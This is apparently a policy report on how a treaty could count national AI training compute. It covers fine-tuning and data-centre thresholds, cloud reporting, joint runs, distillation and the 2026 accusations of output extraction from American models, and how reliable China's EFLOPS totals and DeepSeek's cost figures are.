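*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes wider gaps in American rules. President Biden's executive order didn't specify whether fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) counted towards its threshold. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have counted fine-tuning only if the original model was trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer could therefore have started with a 10^25-operation model and fine-tuned it without the added operations counting.

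Pistillo and Villalobos don't want regulators to count all fine-tuning, most of which uses less than 1% of the computing spent on pretraining. By the end of 2024 the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models, far too many for a regulator to follow. They would count further training once it exceeds 15% of the original amount. The figure comes from a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's loss to the computing used to train it. They took a 2% drop in loss as the smallest improvement that researchers could reliably detect, and calculated how much more computing it would take:

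extra computing = 0.98^(−1/0.15) − 1 ≈ 14.4%

They then rounded up. Their rule applies to further training "in one instance or in the aggregate", so five companies that each added 4% would cross the line together. This is a clear improvement on the EU's one-third rule, which counts each company's contribution separately. It also requires more information, because the fifth company has to know how much computing the other four used. A record of that computing would have to be passed on with the model. Companies can require this by contract when they sell or license a model privately, but anyone can download an open model and continue training it without telling its developer.

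The 15% threshold is based on the link between computing and pretraining loss. It works less well for newer kinds of training, such as the reasoning training behind OpenAI's o1, which probably stayed below the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that small amounts of training sometimes have large effects. The treaty would have to rely on capability tests for such models, because adding a few per cent to a state's total wouldn't solve the problem.

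Developers can also enlarge a finished model and train the bigger version, which Pistillo and Villalobos estimate saves between 20% and 76% of the computing. They suggest adjusting the count for the saving, but a model trained this way with 1.5 units would then count as anything from 1.9 to 6.3, a range that includes the example's floor. That is too wide for a formula that sets a state's duties. The treaty would do better to count the operations actually used to train both the original model and the enlarged one.

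### Linked data centres

The American rule of November 2026 on remote access to chips applies its threshold to data centres instead of training runs. The threshold covers a single data centre or a group of "linked data centres", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator therefore can't avoid the threshold by dividing one large cluster among several buildings, even in different countries.

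The clause is much less useful against splitting by stage. A developer could finish one stage at one site and move the model to another, and the two sites might never operate as a unified whole. It is also unclear whether the clause covers data centres that belong to different companies and work together only for one customer's run. The Bureau of Industry and Security is taking comments until January 19, 2027, and Morrison Foerster singles out the threshold and the aggregation method as points for industry to raise. The firm also advises operators with several sites to consider whether to separate the computing that serves restricted customers from the rest. Such a separation could be ordinary compliance or a way to stay below the threshold.

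To apply a similar clause, a treaty body would need to know how sites are connected and how much of each site a customer uses. Governments may be unwilling to give other states a map of the networks between their data centres. The clause also measures how much computing a customer could use at once, so it can't provide the number of operations for a national total. The treaty body could still use it to decide which groups of sites to ask about.

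### Registering smaller sites

A treaty can require owners to register computing sites that are far too small to host a counted run on their own. Biden's order set its reporting level for clusters at 10^20 operations per second. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would require owners to register anything above the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, about 1/6,000 of that level.

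Rahman points out that every such floor proposed or enacted so far considers only computing speed. Memory also matters, because it limits the size of the model a site can hold. He proposes also registering any site with more than 1,280 gigabytes of the fast memory used in AI chips, the amount in 16 H100s. He estimates that this would raise the cost of secretly training a model with 10^25 operations by about half, while ordinary research workstations and single servers would stay exempt. Evasion would still be possible, but it would require more sites and therefore more staff who might report it.

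A register of sites would require countries to share only each site's owner, location and capacity, which change slowly. It would show where the chips are but not which jobs belong to the same model. It would also depend on owners registering their sites, so the treaty body would need other evidence to find unregistered ones. Governments would probably refuse to list some military sites, and the treaty would need a rule for counting those.

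### Reports from cloud companies

Cloud companies that share information can connect pieces of a run that look unrelated at each site. Seferis and Fist note that these companies already record which chips a customer rents and for how long, along with network traffic and energy use. They propose that cloud companies verify their customers' identities and report large jobs to each other or to a central body, using code numbers in place of customers' names. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a related proposal by Egan and Heim, in which each company adds up a customer's chip-hours and issues a warning when the total reaches a set fraction of the regulatory threshold.

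In the example, suppose cloud companies have to report any customer that uses more than 0.5 units. The developer that rents 1 unit from each of four companies triggers four reports, which the central body adds up to 4 units. To avoid any report, the developer would have to spread the run over at least eight companies, or sixteen if the reporting level were halved.

The treaty's central body can add up the reports only if every company uses the same code for the same customer. A developer could rent through four subsidiaries, so the code has to identify the ultimate parent. Chips that a developer owns don't appear in anyone's rental records, so the central body would have to rely on the site register and the developer's own report to count them.

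Seferis and Fist conclude that regulators could probably detect compute structuring, but they assume that fewer than ten cloud companies can host the most advanced training. As better algorithms cut the computing needed to train a capable model, more companies will be able to host that training. They also assume that developers want to finish within about 18 months. A patient developer could spread its work more thinly, although its model might be out of date by the end.

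They regard politics as the main obstacle, since the United States, the EU and China would have to exchange records about each other's companies. A treaty could limit what they exchange by having each government collect its own cloud companies' reports and send the central body only customer codes and totals. The body would ask for more only when a code appeared in several countries and the combined total passed the floor. Reports can show that one customer used 4 units, but not always that it used them for one model. Software can recognise AI training from power and network use with about 95% accuracy when customers cooperate, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work.

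### Sharing the charge for a joint run

When several developers train a model together, the treaty must specify how much of the run counts toward each developer's home state. Suppose a developer in state A and a developer in state C replace one of A's 4-unit runs with a joint run of the same size. The developer in A supplies 3 units and the one in C supplies 1. Apart from this run, A has 8 units and C has 3.

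| How the treaty shares the joint run | A | C | Does A have heavier duties? |
|---|---|---|---|
| By computing supplied | 11 | 4 | Yes |
| Equally | 10 | 5 | No |
| All to the coordinator's state, here C | 8 | 7 | No |
| In full to both states | 12 | 7 | Yes |

The EU's guidelines usually treat the coordinator of a consortium as the provider of its model, though the Commission decides case by case. This suits a law that must hold one company responsible for each model. Under a treaty with the same rule, the partners could name the developer in C as coordinator. Control over the model's parameters would be a better test, and the Commission already considers it when deciding which company has modified a model.

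If each state is charged for the computing its developer supplies, the partners can change the split by changing who rents the computing. If the developer in C rents another 1.1 units in its own name and its partner pays it back, A's share falls to 1.9 and its total to 9.9. Charging both states for the full run removes the benefit of such arrangements. A treaty could also do this for a relocated run.

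Charging the full run to a minor partner's home state would be unreasonable. A university that supplied 1% of the computing would add 4 units to its state's figure. The treaty could set a minimum share, perhaps 10%, and charge the states of smaller contributors only for what they supplied. Partners would gain little by splitting into many small contributors, because the counting floor would still apply to the whole run and every operation would still be charged to some state.

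Decentralised projects would mostly fall under the provision for small contributors. If a project has an organiser, the treaty can require the organiser to report the run's total compute and the contributors' home countries, and can count the whole run against the organiser's state if the organiser controls the finished model. A project with no organiser would have nobody to file that report. It would still have to recruit people with chips, which is difficult to do in secret, so the treaty body might learn of the run but be unable to divide it among states.

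## Counting models trained on the outputs of foreign models

Distillation trains one model, called the student, on the outputs of another, called the teacher. It can keep a state's compute figure low because another developer, often abroad, has already done the compute-intensive training of the teacher.

Suppose that in the three-state example, C's developer replaces its 3-unit run with a 1-unit student that is just as capable. The student is below the counting floor of 2 units, so C's figure falls from 3 to 0. If one of A's developers replaced a 4-unit run in the same way, A's figure would fall from 12 to 8, and A would no longer have its heavier duties.

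### From teacher to student

The developer first writes prompts in the areas where it wants the student to improve, such as programming. The teacher answers them, ideally with its reasoning written out. The developer throws away poor answers, trains the student to predict the rest token by token, and then tests the student on problems it hasn't seen. *DistillGuard* (2026), a study of defences against distillation, uses a small version of this process, with 10,000 prompts and three tests. Its student is an existing model, and training changes only a small set of added parameters.

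Worked answers from a teacher model save computing because the student model doesn't have to find them by trial and error. In reinforcement learning, a model that solves a hard problem once in 100 attempts has to generate about 100 attempts for each success it can learn from, while a teacher model that can solve the problem reliably may need only one attempt.

Developers can also use a stronger teacher model to remove errors from training data or to grade a student model's attempts during reinforcement learning, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the American security think tank CNAS. A teacher that only grades attempts may leave none of its own text in the training data, in which case an inspector who searched the data for copied answers would find none.

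The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, explains that a student model's capability depends partly on how many outputs its developer can get from the teacher model and partly on how much compute the developer has for training. A national compute total includes only the training compute.

### Own models, open models and unauthorised extraction

AI companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones for customers, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) notes. This does little to distort a national metric, because the original model's training already counts toward the same state. If a foreign subsidiary trains the smaller model, both models still count toward one state under a rule that assigns a subsidiary's models to its parent company's state.

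Developers also distil models that others have released openly. The Allen Institute for AI, an American research institute, used distillation for its Olmo 3 model, according to CNAS. Anyone can download an open model and run it on their own chips, so the training data is generated in the student model's state. Some companies sell access to their models for distillation, and OpenAI offers customers tools for it.

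Unauthorised extraction means collecting a closed model's outputs in bulk against its developer's terms. The closed model, or teacher, runs on its developer's chips or those of a cloud company that serves it. CNAS points out that this also frees computing for the developer of the student, the model trained on those outputs, to use for something else.

Whether a developer had permission to train on a teacher's outputs does not affect the student's capabilities, but it does affect what a treaty body can find out. A developer that uses an open model can say so, while one that breaks a competitor's terms has good reason not to. Permission also affects whether it would be fair to count the student against the teacher's state. Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum worry most that a student can pick up a teacher's abilities without the safeguards the teacher's developer built around them.

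### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. It based these attributions on IP addresses and request metadata, and in some cases on what other companies had seen.

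The totals grew quickly. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a web report from an American technology and security think tank, cites a further 28.8 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba-affiliated operators between April 22 and June 5. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) extended the accusations to seven laboratories and gave counts for five of them.

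| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The other two were SenseTime and MiniMax. The totals cover different periods, so they are a poor basis for ranking the campaigns. If Alibaba's campaign ran for the full three months, it averaged about 1.6 million exchanges a day, only about twice DeepSeek's rate. The February, June and September figures also overlap in places, so adding them together would double-count some activity.

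An exchange isn't the same as a training example, either. Anthropic reports that Zhipu used most of the exchanges in one ten-day period to clean up outputs it had already collected. Anthropic also reports that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training.

Outsiders can't check these counts, because only Anthropic has the logs. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses, and it argues that the campaigns strengthen the case for export controls on chips, which it supports. But OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a similar effort, which began in the first week of July, to extract the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, reports that OpenAI named Moonshot.

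In September 2026, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They name DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and describe distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy. They allege that the six companies extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models from late 2024 on, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

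The advisory gives little of the evidence behind these claims, and at least one of its dates can't be right. The agencies list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release that model until September 2025. The general accusation may still be true, but a treaty body couldn't use the list to work out which teacher model contributed to which student model.

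Anthropic reported in October that early evidence suggests its new defences cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99% (*Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*, 2026). A Reuters story carried by the Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), quotes the company as saying that distillers extracted 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before, which is the same reduction but for reasoning only. Anthropic can measure only the extraction it detects, and the new defences do not affect data that laboratories already hold. A 99% cut in a campaign the size of Alibaba's would still leave about 1.5 million exchanges, 150 times the number of prompts in the DistillGuard experiments.

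### The replies from China

China's Commerce Ministry called the advisory's claims groundless and without legal basis, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, accused Washington of a double standard and promised countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese firms. Beijing had already accused American companies in July of training on Chinese models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026).

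Replies from the companies themselves are harder to find. In June, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reported that Alibaba had not answered the Global Times's request for comment on the accusation. The article quoted Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic also accused three months later. Tian said that Anthropic was trying to hold back Chinese competitors.

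The ministry is right that distillation is a neutral technique, and Anthropic agrees that it is often legitimate. The two disagree about whether these companies took outputs they had no right to. That question could largely be left to the courts, but a risk metric has to account for how much capability the student models gained.

### How much capability distillation adds

*The Distillation Game* (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, on worked answers from three commercial models. It compared the result with the original model and with a version trained only on questions and final answers. GSM8K is a set of school-level word problems, and MATH is a set of harder competition problems.

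| What the student trained on | Score on GSM8K | Score on MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and final answers | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Worked answers from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Worked answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| Worked answers from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8% | 14.8% |

Worked answers raised the score by about 50 percentage points over final answers alone on the school problems, but by between 1 and 5 points on the competition problems. Part of the larger gain may come from the student learning to write out its steps before answering, which it could also learn from worked examples that no frontier model wrote. The student, with 3 billion parameters, is also far smaller than the models that would matter for a treaty, and the gain varies too much between the two mathematics tests to provide a single correction factor for a national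 metric.

In an OpenAI experiment on coding and defensive security work, student models trained on the teacher's exact reasoning did better than those trained on summaries (O'Shei, 2026, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*). In its own experiments, Anthropic found "significant uplift" from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, but it gives no number. It also found that distillation can help a student towards dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects. If so, a treaty body couldn't clear a student by checking its training data for dangerous topics.

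For the Chinese models, researchers know much more about the scale of access than about its effect. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute that Anthropic's 16 million exchanges amounted to 150 to 400 billion tokens. CNAS concludes that even a third of that total would be orders of magnitude larger than the 6.4 billion tokens that Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used to fine-tune its R1 reasoning model. But a third would be only 8 to 21 times as large, and the laboratories didn't have equal numbers of exchanges. At the same number of tokens per exchange, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would come to 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, less than the R1 dataset.

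CNAS says that settling the question would require training the same Chinese base model twice under identical conditions, with and without the distilled data. Outsiders have neither the base model nor the data, and the training would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. CNAS still thinks the evidence is strong enough for governments to act on, because capable firms in a very competitive market wouldn't put so much effort into distillation if it didn't help them.

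A decision at ByteDance gives that argument some indirect support. In 2023 ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly barred its researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted that their progress would be slower (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). So at least one well-informed person expected distillation to help. But we can't tell how large the benefit is from his expectation or from the other firms' spending.

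The gap between American and Chinese models doesn't settle it either. By SCSP's approximate readings of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the lead of the best American model over the best Chinese one shrank from 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then widened to 9 by November 2025. Most of the narrowing therefore happened before the campaigns that the three agencies describe, or just as they were starting. Earlier distillation may have gone unnoticed, but the timing doesn't suggest that distillation alone closed the gap. SCSP also warns that convergence doesn't establish causation, and it recognises real Chinese engineering gains.

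### How much compute it saves

Anthropic and the three agencies agree that distillation saves time and money, but neither puts a figure on the saving. A treaty would want to know the ratio

saving factor = compute needed without the teacher ÷ compute used with it

In the example, C's developer needed 3 units without a teacher and 1 with one, a factor of 3. That number is invented, and estimating a real one would require separating the effect of distillation from ordinary progress. If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a developer can cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third in a little over seven months without any teacher. A treaty body that saw C match last year's 3-unit model with 1 unit couldn't tell from the numbers alone how much of the saving came from distillation.

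The factor would probably also differ between students, because it depends on how good the teacher is, how many of its outputs the developer has and which abilities the developer wants to copy. Drafters therefore can't multiply every distilled model's compute by the same constant.

### Four counting rules

Suppose the teacher for C's student was one of A's 4-unit models, and generating the training data took another 0.02 units. B stays at zero. Worldwide computing use is 13.02 units, down from 15 before C's developer switched to distillation.

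| Counting rule | A | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the teacher | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Add the compute that generated the training data | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Charge the student by tested capability | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| Charge the teacher's state for the student | 15 | 0 | 15 |

Ignoring the teacher is the simplest rule. It never counts an operation twice, and it does not penalize states that build on open models. However, it lets any state with access to a strong teacher lower its figure without giving up capability. Removing the counting floor would raise C's figure only to 1.

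#### Adding the compute behind the training data

Applied to a foreign teacher, the European Union's practice of counting synthetic data would charge C for the computing that A's model used to write the answers. A common approximation is

generation compute ≈ 2 × parameters used per token × tokens generated

A teacher model that uses 200 billion parameters for each token (an invented figure) would need 1.6 × 10^23 operations, or 0.0016 units, to generate 400 billion tokens, the top of Lambert's estimate for the three laboratories together. Even Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, at 25,000 tokens each, would take only about 0.015 units. C's figure would rise from 1 to about 1.02 and stay below the floor.

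The rule has so little effect because answering questions takes much less compute than training a model that can answer them. It matters more when a small model learns from a very large amount of synthetic data, as Microsoft's phi-4 did. That is a good reason to count synthetic data, but it won't solve the problem of foreign teacher models.

It would also be awkward to apply. C's developer knows how many tokens it collected, but only A's developer knows how many parameters the teacher used, so the treaty body would need to set a standard amount of compute per token. If fifty developers trained on the same public dataset, the treaty body would count the compute used to generate it fifty times, unless it added that compute to a total only once, as with a shared base model. If A's figure covered all its computing and not just training runs, A's total would already include that compute.

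The rule is also harder on honest developers. A developer that runs an open model on its own chips has records of the work and would report it, while one that secretly collects a closed model's outputs would probably report nothing.

Drafters could also add the computing used to train the teacher. C would then have 1 + 4 = 5 units, more than the 3 its model is worth. Ten such students would add 40 units to the world total for a single 4-unit run.

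#### Charging for tested capability

Charging by capability is the only one of the four rules that leaves C at 3. The treaty body would test the student, find models trained without a teacher that have similar scores, and charge C for the compute used to train them. It would have to keep updating the comparison as algorithms improved, and the student's developer could still try to make it score badly.

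In one sense A's training run now counts twice, at 4 units in A and again through the student in C. This is reasonable for a risk metric, because two developers now have capable models and C's may have weaker safeguards. But the rule can be unfair to states that build on open models. Suppose a developer in A openly releases a model worth 3 units, and ten small states use it to train students of equal ability, perhaps for their own languages. The treaty would count 30 units against them in total, even though anyone could already get those abilities by downloading the original.

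A fairer rule would count a student model toward its state's figure only when it scores clearly higher in tests than the best openly available model. Developers that adapted open models would then rarely add to their state's figure. But each new open release would let other states train stronger students without raising their own figures, so the treaty would have to count the release itself toward some state's figure.

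#### Charging the teacher's state

Charging the teacher's state makes some sense for open releases, because the developer chooses to release the model and the release is public. The treaty could add one charge for the release, however many student models are trained on the model's outputs. Such a charge would discourage open releases, and the states that rely on them most would probably object.

The rule works badly for unauthorised extraction. Suppose A has cut its own training to 8 units, as the treaty intended. If a developer in C then distils one of A's models without permission, A's figure rises to 11 and A takes on heavier duties for something it tried to prevent. A hostile state could distil a rival's models partly to raise the rival's figure. If A were outside the treaty, the extra 3 units would not be charged to any country.

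Supporters could reply that the rule would encourage companies to protect their models better, and effort does seem to improve protection. In an OpenAI test that O'Shei reports, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. But companies that sell access to closed models already want to keep competitors from copying those models. Better protection of one model can also push distillers towards another. Anthropic reports that Zhipu gave up on copying the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Fable model, then turned to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model because Zhipu's staff thought these two had weaker safeguards.

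Hiding a model's reasoning also reduces safety. O'Shei objects that customers need to see the reasoning to notice when an AI agent is going wrong and stop it before it does damage.

The worst effect of this rule would be less disclosure. Most of what outsiders know about these campaigns comes from the American companies that reported them. Each report would raise the United States' figure, giving the US government a reason to discourage the next one. The treaty body would also have to rule on who trained on whose models, with the American and Chinese governments each accusing the other's companies.

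#### Finding the students to test

The most workable combination would count student models by how far their tested capability exceeds the open baseline, count open releases against the developers' states, and count nothing against the victims of unauthorised extraction. The treaty body would then have to find the student models. It could not use compute to decide which models to test, as is usual, because a 1-unit student is below the compute floor.

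Providers' records of suspected distillation could help identify some of these student models, and a provider would have little reason to withhold the records if they couldn't raise its own state's figure. But they wouldn't identify every student. Anthropic says SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, so Anthropic's logs would show the original users, not SenseTime. The treaty body could also test every widely used new model, whatever its reported compute. This would detect students that had been released, but not those that a company or government kept for its own use.

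## How reliable self-reported compute and training-cost figures are

A treaty body would get most of its numbers from the governments and companies it regulates. China already publishes a national total for AI computing several times a year, and some developers have disclosed what they spend on training. China and these developers produced the figures for planners, investors and researchers, and the figures are hard to use for anything else without knowing what they include.

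### China's national total

Chinese officials measure AI computing in EFLOPS, or 10^18 arithmetic operations a second. This describes how fast the country's chips could work, not how much training they did. The state news agency Xinhua reported that China had 2,592 EFLOPS at the end of September 2026, 146% more than a year earlier (周 and 赵, 2026, *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS*).

| End of | AI computing, EFLOPS | Change since the row above |
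|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 90 | |
| June 2025 | 788 | +776% |
| September 2025 | 1,054 (implied by the 146% growth) | +34% |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | +51% |
| March 2026 | 1,880 | +18% |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | +16% |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | +19% |

The first step, from 90 to 788, can't be real growth, because nobody installs that many chips in half a year. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) puts AI compute at 90 at the end of 2024, out of a total of 280 that also covers general computing. Six months later, a vice-minister announced 788 for AI alone, according to Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会* (2025).

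The jump from 90 EFLOPS reported for 2024 to 1,590 a year later is probably due to a change in number format, which alters a chip's rated speed. The recent totals use 16-bit numbers, according to China's National Data Administration for its December 2025 figure and the state broadcaster CGTN (2026) for March 2026. The older totals probably used 32-bit numbers. MIIT's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure*, a 2023 industry ministry policy, set a 2025 target of just over 300 EFLOPS for all computing, with about 35% of it for AI. The AI share would be about 105 EFLOPS, which is close to the 2024 figure but a fifteenth of the later one.

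The rise of about half in the last quarter of 2025 is also odd, since no later quarter had nearly as large a rise. Perhaps many sites opened before the end of the year, or officials started counting sites they had missed. The published totals don't separate new chips from newly counted ones, so a treaty body would have to ask for that breakdown.

### One set of chips, many totals

The table below shows the total rated speed of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, calculated in different ways. Sparsity, a feature that skips some of the arithmetic in a fixed pattern, doubles the advertised speed but is of little use in most training.

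| Convention | Speed per chip, trillion operations a second | Total for 10,000 chips, EFLOPS |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 67 | 0.67 |
| 16-bit | 989 | 9.9 |
| 8-bit | 1,979 | 19.8 |
| 8-bit with sparsity | 3,958 | 39.6 |
| 16-bit, if training reaches 40% of rated speed | 396 | 4.0 |

The largest total is 59 times the smallest, and a government could defend any of them. If all of China's chips performed like H100s, measuring at 32-bit precision again would cut its reported total from 2,592 EFLOPS to about 176 with no change in hardware. The actual reduction could be larger or smaller, depending on the mix of chips.

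Assuming the September figure uses 16-bit numbers, it equals about 2.6 million H100s. With 8-bit numbers, it would equal only 1.3 million. The 16-bit result is close to the 2.7 million in the ChinaTalk tally, but the tally includes access to Western clouds and the official figure presumably doesn't, so the match may be partly coincidence.

The Star's *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) shows how comparing figures measured in different ways can mislead. The ministry's total for March was more than 6,000 times China's computing power on the Top500, a ranking of supercomputers, and some experts took this as a sign of a hidden pool of computing. But the Top500 uses a 64-bit test, in which an H100 is about 15 times slower than in 16-bit work, so number format accounts for a factor of perhaps 15. The Top500 also lists only machines whose owners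 submit them, and most of the remaining factor of 400 probably comes from ordinary AI data centres that nobody would enter.

### Idle, planned and unmonitored capacity

Huanqiu's account describes the data centre racks as "in use", so China's figures seem to cover operating sites. TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026) reports a 2030 target almost four times the September total, and a press release that mixed the two could badly mislead readers about current capacity.

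Sites in operation still have idle chips. *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (闫, 2026) puts the overall utilisation rate of computing facilities across China at 71.4% in mid-2026. That average doesn't distinguish AI chips from general servers. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, found in November 2025 that the load on AI computing sites varied widely, especially at those built by local governments and state-backed companies. A treaty has to specify whether idle chips count. They add nothing to this year's training, but their owner could start a large run on them next week. Leaving them out would also give owners a reason to report working chips as idle.

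The central government can't easily check some of the reports behind the total. According to CGTN, 1.37 million of the 1.88 million PFLOPS of capacity is connected to a national monitoring platform (1,000 PFLOPS make one EFLOPS). Even if Beijing wanted to give a treaty body an accurate figure, it would have to rely on owners for the remaining 27% or so.

The unit used to report compute may change. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Computing power paradigm shift spurs Shanghai's AI infrastructure push* (2026) describes a move towards measuring computing by the tokens that models process, because cloud companies charge by the token. Tokens are a suitable unit for selling the use of finished models, but not for measuring training. A more efficient model can also process more tokens on the same chips.

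Western governments publish less data relevant to AI. Since 2024, the EU has required data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report to a central database, but the database is designed to improve energy efficiency, not to count AI chips. In the United States, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that data centres of all kinds used 176 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, about 4.4% of national consumption. A 2025 OECD working paper counts the public cloud regions in each country that offer AI chips, but not the chips themselves. These figures cannot be compared with China's 2,592 EFLOPS to determine which country has more computing power.

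The simplest fix is for governments to report chips instead of EFLOPS. If governments list how many chips of each model are at each site, and whether they are running, the treaty body can apply the same conversion to everyone. It can also recalculate old totals when the conversion changes.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The best-known training-cost figure in AI comes from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Its technical report for the V3 model, published in December 2024, gives the hours of chip time for each stage of training and assumes a rental price of $2 an hour for an H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China.

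| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Later training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

DeepSeek didn't pay the training cost it reported, because it used its own cluster of 2,048 chips. It calculated the cost by multiplying the measured chip-hours by an assumed hourly price. At $4 an hour, the same run would cost $11.2 million. Buying the cluster would have cost about $60 million at an assumed $30,000 a chip, excluding buildings, networks and power.

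The reported hours are plausible for a model of this size. A common rule of thumb is that training takes 6 operations per parameter used for each token of training data. V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. To finish in the reported hours, each chip would have needed to run at about 35% of its 16-bit rated speed, which is normal.

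DeepSeek states in its report that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. The figure also excludes salaries. The excluded research may be large. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pretraining improvements used in V3 and Meta's Llama 3, and estimated the compute used to develop each. Among those that took significant resources, the compute required doubled every year. DeepSeek didn't invent all of these improvements, so counting the compute for all of them would overstate how much it used.

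Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) point out in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that the $5.6 million also leaves out the cost of training a version of R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model, whose outputs were partly used to train V3. They conclude that the real cost was much greater.

DeepSeek later published a figure for R1, in a *Nature* paper of September 2025: 147,000 H800 hours, or $294,000 at the same $2 an hour. That is only about 5% of V3's cost, which weakens the objection about the teacher's reasoning training. But V3 learned from an earlier internal version of R1, whose cost DeepSeek hasn't given. The R1 figure also covers only the training added to V3's base model, so quoting $294,000 as the cost of a reasoning model leaves out $5.3 million of pretraining.

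Outside estimates varied with what they measured and, to some extent, with who made them. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on chips and servers over its history. That is about 90 times the V3 figure, but it covers the whole company's equipment, so both could be right. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that month that his company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that V3's cost was roughly in line with the usual fall in costs. He competes with DeepSeek and was arguing for export controls, but he accepted its figure for V3. Epoch AI, which doesn't sell models, estimated that R1's reinforcement learning cost about $1 million, before DeepSeek disclosed a much lower figure.

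### What American developers disclosed in 2026

American developers have disclosed a good deal about money this year but much less about compute. Anthropic's main statement on compute came from Kaplan, who said that most of its 2026 Claude models used no more than 10^26 operations but gave no exact figures.

Anthropic's spending is better known. It spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's Epoch AI analysis, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. At $2 an hour per H100, $10 billion would rent enough H100 time for about 70 training runs of 10^26 operations each. Anthropic didn't do 70 such runs in three months, because the money also pays for serving customers, experiments and future capacity.

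In September, Anthropic released measurements of how it allocates its computing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that safety work took about 6% of the computing for AI research and development, and research driven by AI itself took about 12%. Both figures cover a single week, July 13 to 20. Without a total, readers can't work out how many operations either activity used. A company that expected outsiders to judge it on one week could also choose a flattering one.

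Stock market filings carry more legal weight because companies can be sued or prosecuted over false statements in them. But the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26 to sell shares, warns that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. Like China's 2030 target, that figure describes future capacity, so a treaty body could learn little from it about this year's training.

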